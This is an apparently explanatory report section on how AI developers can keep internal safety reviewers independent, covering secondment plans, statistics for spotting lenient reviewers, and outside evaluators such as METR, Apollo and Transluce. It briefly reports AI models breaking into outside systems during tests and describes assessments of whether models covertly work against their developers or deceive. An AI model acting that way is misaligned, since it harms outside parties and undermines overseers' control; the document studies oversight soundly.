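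The best arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later split the work between its own staff and outside auditors, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. An AI developer with a few weeks to set up a team could follow a similar path, starting with an outside firm that examines access controls and decision-making. Giving that firm the model itself or the methods for defeating its safeguards would be riskier. The preference for an internal chief is therefore sound for a developer of dangerous models, as long as the committee can reach the outside specialists without going through the chief.

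### Anthropic's redirection of 150 engineers

Anthropic has shown that a developer can move staff quickly when its leaders consider the work urgent. In early April 2026, its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic set strict conditions for each team to meet before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer.

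Anthropic disclosed the move on 31 August, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests, so some coverage made it look like a response to those incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also described the company as "seconding" the engineers. Unlike staff seconded to audit, they did first-line work, improving the company's defences, and went back when their team met its conditions rather than on a fixed date.

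The 150 engineers equalled nearly 3% of Anthropic's workforce in September. A company that can spare that many people for a few months can probably spare a dozen for longer. Few product engineers may know how to test a dangerous model, but they could more easily review access controls and logs. However, anyone who helped redesign these controls in the spring should not review that work in the autumn, so an emergency effort can leave fewer people to review the systems it improves.

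### A plan for 24 posts

A large developer that wants 24 reviewers in internal audit might fill 12 of the posts, including the chief's, with career staff and the other 12 with engineers seconded for 18 months. It would then need eight new secondees each year (12 ÷ 1.5). If each takes three months to learn the work, two are learning at any time on average (8 × 3 ÷ 12). If each also spends the last month of the term handing over, that takes up another two-thirds of a post (8 × 1 ÷ 12), leaving about nine of the 12 secondees fully available for reviews.

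Half the team is temporary, which is a high share compared with about a third of the technical staff at INPO, but an even split lets every engineer work with a career auditor. The company also has to replace career staff. If one in five leaves each year, it needs two or three new ones, so it must find ten or eleven people a year in all.

The look-back rule makes it important to draw the engineers from several units. Under a 12-month rule, the eight who arrived in the past year may not review their former units. If they came evenly from four units, each unit loses only two reviewers, but if all eight came from one unit, none of them can review it. The written agreement for secondments keeps an engineer away from her home team for the whole posting, which raises the number of restricted engineers from eight to 12.

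The next table shows how many of the 24 could review one of the units that supply engineers, assuming that the career staff are fully trained and have no conflicts. It leaves out people who are learning or handing over.

| Rule | Engineers come evenly from four units | All engineers come from one unit |
|---|---|---|
| No review of the former unit for 12 months | 2 excluded, about 20 available | 8 excluded, about 15 available |
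| No review of the home team during the posting | 3 excluded, 19 available | 12 excluded, 12 available |

If the seconded engineers come from four units, the stricter rule leaves about one fewer reviewer available for each unit. If they all come from one unit, only career auditors can review that unit, and they may not know enough to challenge its engineers. The company should therefore take no more than a quarter of its seconded staff from any one unit, even if that unit has the best volunteers.

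The plan also reduces the home teams' capacity. If each of the four units has 30 engineers and receives no replacements, it loses three people, or 10% of its staff. A single unit supplying all 12 would lose 40%. With replacements, the loss is much smaller. If each replacement needs three months to learn the job and each returning engineer needs a month to catch up, eight rotations a year take up 32 months of work, or about 2% of what the units' 120 engineers could do.

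The financial cost depends on how much the company thinks an engineer is worth. At Anthropic's rates, base pay for 12 staff software engineers would be between $4.2 million and $10.2 million a year. Multiplying Anthropic's revenue per employee by 12 gives about $79 million, but this almost certainly overstates the loss, because most of the revenue would continue without them. Both figures are small for a company that took in $33 billion in nine months. The shortage of experts is a more serious limit, since 12 people would be about a tenth of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at Anthropic. The developer could reduce the strain by filling posts that don't involve testing models with security and product engineers.

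### A company that can spare three people

A smaller developer with only three posts should give one to a permanent head of review and the other two to engineers seconded from different teams, on 18-month terms that start nine months apart. In the nine months between arrivals, the newer engineer spends the first three months learning and the older one spends the last month handing over, which leaves five months when both can do full work.

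The head leads every review, so the team can do only one at a time. The company should wait to review each engineer's home team until the other engineer has finished training. If both engineers came from the same team, the head would have to review that team alone or pay for outside help.

Even if a small company's engineers come from different teams, each reviews the other's friends. Because both know this, they could go easy on each other's teams without ever discussing it. The larger company can mostly avoid this problem. The small company's board committee should hire an outside evaluator for about eight weeks a year to repeat one test on each team, choosing the tests after the engineers have submitted their results. If the company can't afford this, it should release models less often, so that its three reviewers have time to check one another's work.

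## Checking whether the independence is real

Reviewers can still tell managers what they want to hear even when a company follows all its rules on assignments, terms and pay. To check for this, a director or outside assessor has to trace individual findings through the company's files and compare reviewers who had different reasons to be lenient.

### Six records to request

| Record | Bad sign | Possible innocent cause | What would help tell them apart |
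|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to the conflict-of-interest rules | They cluster just before launches, or the same manager keeps asking for them | The only other expert on the system has left | Whether the company tried to hire or borrow a replacement |
| Changes between draft and final reports | Severity ratings fall after the reviewed team comments, with no new evidence on file | The team corrected a factual mistake | Whether comments ever lead to a higher rating |
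| Overdue repairs | Serious flaws stay open through several releases while minor ones close quickly | The serious flaws need a redesign | Whether someone outside the team approved the delay and a temporary safeguard |
| Reviewers' later promotions | Lenient reviewers rise faster than strict ones | The lenient reviewers were better engineers, or had sounder systems to review | Their appraisals from before the posting |
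| Refused or late access | Refusals concern the evidence for the company's main safety claims | The material contains customer data or legal advice | Whether another reviewer could inspect it, and whether the report disclosed the gap |
| Private meetings with the board | Executives attend, or meetings disappear from the calendar in the weeks before a launch | A director was ill, or the quarter was quiet | Whether the chief audit executive asked for a meeting and did not get one |

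Each sign may have an innocent cause, so a director should use it to decide which files to open. A record with no refusals can also be a warning, because a team that has had no request refused in two years may have stopped asking for anything sensitive.

The director should pick the reports herself from a complete list and ask for the test logs, drafts and comments behind them, because a manager who prepares the sample can leave out the awkward cases. If managers had softened one report in ten, a random sample of 20 would include at least one softened report 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If they had softened only one in 50, the chance would fall to 33%, so she should also read every report on a model that launched within a month of the review.

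A finding can be softened by omitting a caveat as well as by lowering a rating. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

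The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, and nothing published suggests that a manager overruled a reviewer. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. A director who compares drafts should therefore check whether statements of uncertainty were removed, as well as whether the conclusions changed.

A pattern of mistakes can also reveal a loss of objectivity. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. A director can learn very little from one such error. If she finds eight errors in a year and all of them make the models look safer, she should be more worried, because errors that were equally likely to go either way would do this only 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). Staff may have rechecked alarming results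 more carefully than reassuring ones, which is a loss of objectivity even if nobody cheated.

Finally, the director should talk to reviewers without their managers present. The director could ask which test they wanted to run and couldn't, and which finding took longest to agree on. Anonymous surveys revealed pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers, but in a team of six, managers could easily guess who gave each answer. An outsider should interview a team that small and report only what several people said.

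### Comparing two kinds of reviewer

These records may show that someone weakened a finding, but not that a reviewer chose to overlook a flaw and wrote nothing down. To detect that, the company can compare the results of reviewers who examine similar work.

In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues did this for American banks. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. A bank therefore can't choose the more lenient examiner in a bad year, and the researchers could compare the ratings each gave the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The states' relative leniency was also associated with costly outcomes, including higher rates of bank failure, which suggests that the federal examiners' strictness was at least partly justified.

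The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Part of the difference came from how much weight each side gave to the local economy, and some came from differences in resources. An AI company that finds a similar gap should likewise check training, workload and time pressure before blaming anyone's career hopes.

A company could copy the design by having career auditors and seconded engineers lead alternate reviews of the same unit. Safeguards change faster than banks, so half the units should start with a career auditor and the other half with an engineer. Otherwise, a general improvement in safeguards between reviews could make whoever went second look lenient.

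### A gap of 15 points

Suppose seconded engineers never review their home teams but do review other teams in their former division. They find at least one flaw that should delay a release in 6 of 60 such reviews (10%). Other reviewers find at least one in 15 of 60 comparable reviews (25%).

Some of that gap could be luck. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 60 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 60), or about 6.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 13 points, so the 95% interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 2 to 28 points. The engineers could be slightly or much more lenient than the others.

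The next table keeps the same two percentages and changes only the number of reviews.

| Reviews in each group | Serious ratings | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 and 5 | 15 points | −8 to 38 points |
| 60 | 6 and 15 | 15 points | 2 to 28 points |
| 200 | 20 and 50 | 15 points | 8 to 22 points |

Twenty reviews in each group would be too few to show whether the groups differ in strictness. The confidence interval includes the engineers being 8 points stricter than their colleagues. Even if both groups were equally strict, a gap of at least 15 points in either direction would appear about 40% of the time. A company would need about 100 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 25%.

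Even 60 reviews can be weaker evidence than they seem. If only four engineers did all 60, one unusually lenient engineer could produce most of the gap. A director who compares many reviewers with one another will probably also find some who look lenient by chance. In 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

A larger sample does not help if managers decide who reviews what. In the following example, both groups are equally strict and rate 35% of high-risk systems and 5% of routine ones as serious. The head of review has sensibly sent most of the high-risk systems to experienced auditors.

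| Reviewers | High-risk systems | Routine systems | Expected serious ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconded engineers | 10, of which 3.5 serious | 50, of which 2.5 serious | 6 of 60 |
| Other reviewers | 40, of which 14 serious | 20, of which 1 serious | 15 of 60 |

The assignments alone produce the whole 15-point gap. Such assignments could also hide leniency, if the head sent the riskiest systems to seconded engineers because those engineers understood the systems best. Random assignment removes this problem on average, since neither group is then more likely to receive the difficult cases. The company can exclude anyone with a conflict of interest and then draw the lead reviewer by lot from those who remain. It should record each draw and any later swap, because a manager could undo the randomness by moving people after the draw.

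A small company may never have 100 reviews to compare. It could instead give the same 40 sets of evidence to a seconded engineer and a career auditor, who rate them without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they agree on 30, and the auditor is stricter on nine of the other ten. If each were equally likely to be the stricter one, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. This method needs far fewer cases because both people judge the same evidence. However, it tests only how those two people interpret evidence, not whether the engineer would have run the awkward test that produced it.

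The stricter reviewer can be wrong. A seconded engineer may know that an alarming log entry comes from a harmless bug, while an auditor who has never seen the bug reports the entry as serious. An outside evaluator should repeat a sample of the tests on which the groups disagree, and the company should check later whether the systems that received mild ratings had more incidents than the others.

### External assessment of internal audit

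The most direct outside check on reviewers in common use is the external assessment of internal audit, which the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards require at least once every five years. The audit team may assess itself if an independent outsider validates the result. An assessor can check whether the chief audit executive really reports to the board, whether the evidence on file supports the conclusions, and whether auditors declared their conflicts of interest.

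Five years between assessments is too long for an AI company. A developer that releases a model every 35 days would release about 52 in that time. The first assessment should take place within a year of setting up the team, and later ones every two years or after a change of chief audit executive.

An assessor who knows auditing may not know AI, so she needs a technical partner. Without one, she could confirm that the team followed its plan for testing a biology filter but not notice that the test attacks were too easy. She may also have a conflict of interest if her firm sells the company other services or hopes to do the next assessment. The board committee should hire her and receive her full report directly, because the chief audit executive wants a favorable one.

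Companies can use auditors from other companies as assessors, but the Institute does not treat two companies that assess each other as independent. Each would have a reason to be lenient. Three or more companies can do this in a circle, with each assessing the next, though rival AI developers would hesitate to open their audit files to a competitor.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside experts at METR have examined Anthropic's risk reports in more technical depth. They reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and a second report, covering Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR had seen in an earlier review, apparently the one in March: five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft of an internal review of the report.

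The draft internal review is the most useful of these for judging a company's own staff. An outsider can use it to see which weaknesses the internal reviewers found and whether the company dealt with them before publishing. However, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, so it could more easily spot a reviewer's bad reasoning than notice that the reviewer had received incomplete logs.

METR's May review of Anthropic's February 2026 report shows why directors should not judge reviewers by whether the final answer was right. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6. METR thought the report itself did not support the conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was too small and its questions were too coarse. An internal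 reviewer who approved Anthropic's argument would have reached the right conclusion by luck.

METR published its original review alongside an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what METR had thought before the company responded. Internal audit could do the same for its board by attaching the first draft to every final report.

Its access grew later in the year. For about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR examined internal data and interviewed employees to learn how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A director could ask whether any internal reviewer had reached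 the same conclusion and, if so, who had responded.

But the public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's own directors, who should receive the unredacted report.

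### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Visiting reviewers see what a company prepares for them. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer, with access closer to an employee's, and so has a better chance of seeing how internal reviewers are treated. Anthropic promised on 12 September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

Anthropic has so far gone further. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may discuss any subject with them except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot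 veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes two lower tiers. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

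OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited task:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
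| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of its monitoring to follow if the two sides agree on the scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception |

Thezvi points out that none of these tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment than the one OpenAI accepted. Still, OpenAI has not ended its relationship with METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to do so.

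Transluce's task comes closest to a check on internal reviewers, because Transluce will judge the tests that OpenAI's staff designed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the six-week project, which was due to start in early December. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An internal audit team could keep a similar record for its own company's directors. However, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is not "employee-like".

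The rules on talking to employees are the biggest obstacle to learning whether reviewers are being pressured. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A red-teamer whose manager has told her to drop a finding would probably not approach Apollo under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, which might contain evidence of such pressure.

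OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. A better rule would let any internal reviewer speak privately to an assessor about interference with her work, as long as she revealed no technical secrets. The assessor could then take the complaint to the board committee without naming her.

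### When outsiders have conflicts too

An outside evaluator can face most of the same pressures as an internal reviewer. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI can also screen the staff Transluce sends. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, but the two sides have not settled the details. A harsh first report could make that return less likely, just as an engineer working as a reviewer might worry that a harsh review would make it harder to go back to her team.

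Refusing payment from AI companies only partly removes an evaluator's dependence on them. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from AI companies, but it accepts access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Losing this support would make an evaluator's work harder, even if it had as much money as before.

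Larger commercial ties create larger conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the models it evaluates. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer that Goodfire turned down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but it is difficult for a company to criticise a client that might buy it.

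People also move between the two sides. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, notes that one of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI. There is no sign that either slanted his advice, and the report deserves credit for disclosing this.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four protections against such conflicts: compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Payment is the hardest to fix. For example, a levy on all developers could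 fund the audits, but somebody would still have to decide who received the money.

The researchers also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Several of the researchers work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would probably gain work if companies adopted the proposals. Their case for deeper access is still sound, but readers should apply the paper's own disclosure rule to it.

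The most useful part of the paper for a director may be its scale of four assurance levels, which describe how far an auditor relies on the company's word. Level 1 is the best current practice. At Level 2, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The researchers recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at Level 4, and the researchers consider Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. An outsider therefore can't yet promise a board that managers have hidden nothing from the internal reviewers.

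Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to every audit conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when those conditions no longer hold. A conclusion that internal reviewers are independent should be treated the same way. If an assessor approves the arrangements in March and the company moves the red team under the head of research in May, the board should treat the approval as void and ask for a new assessment.
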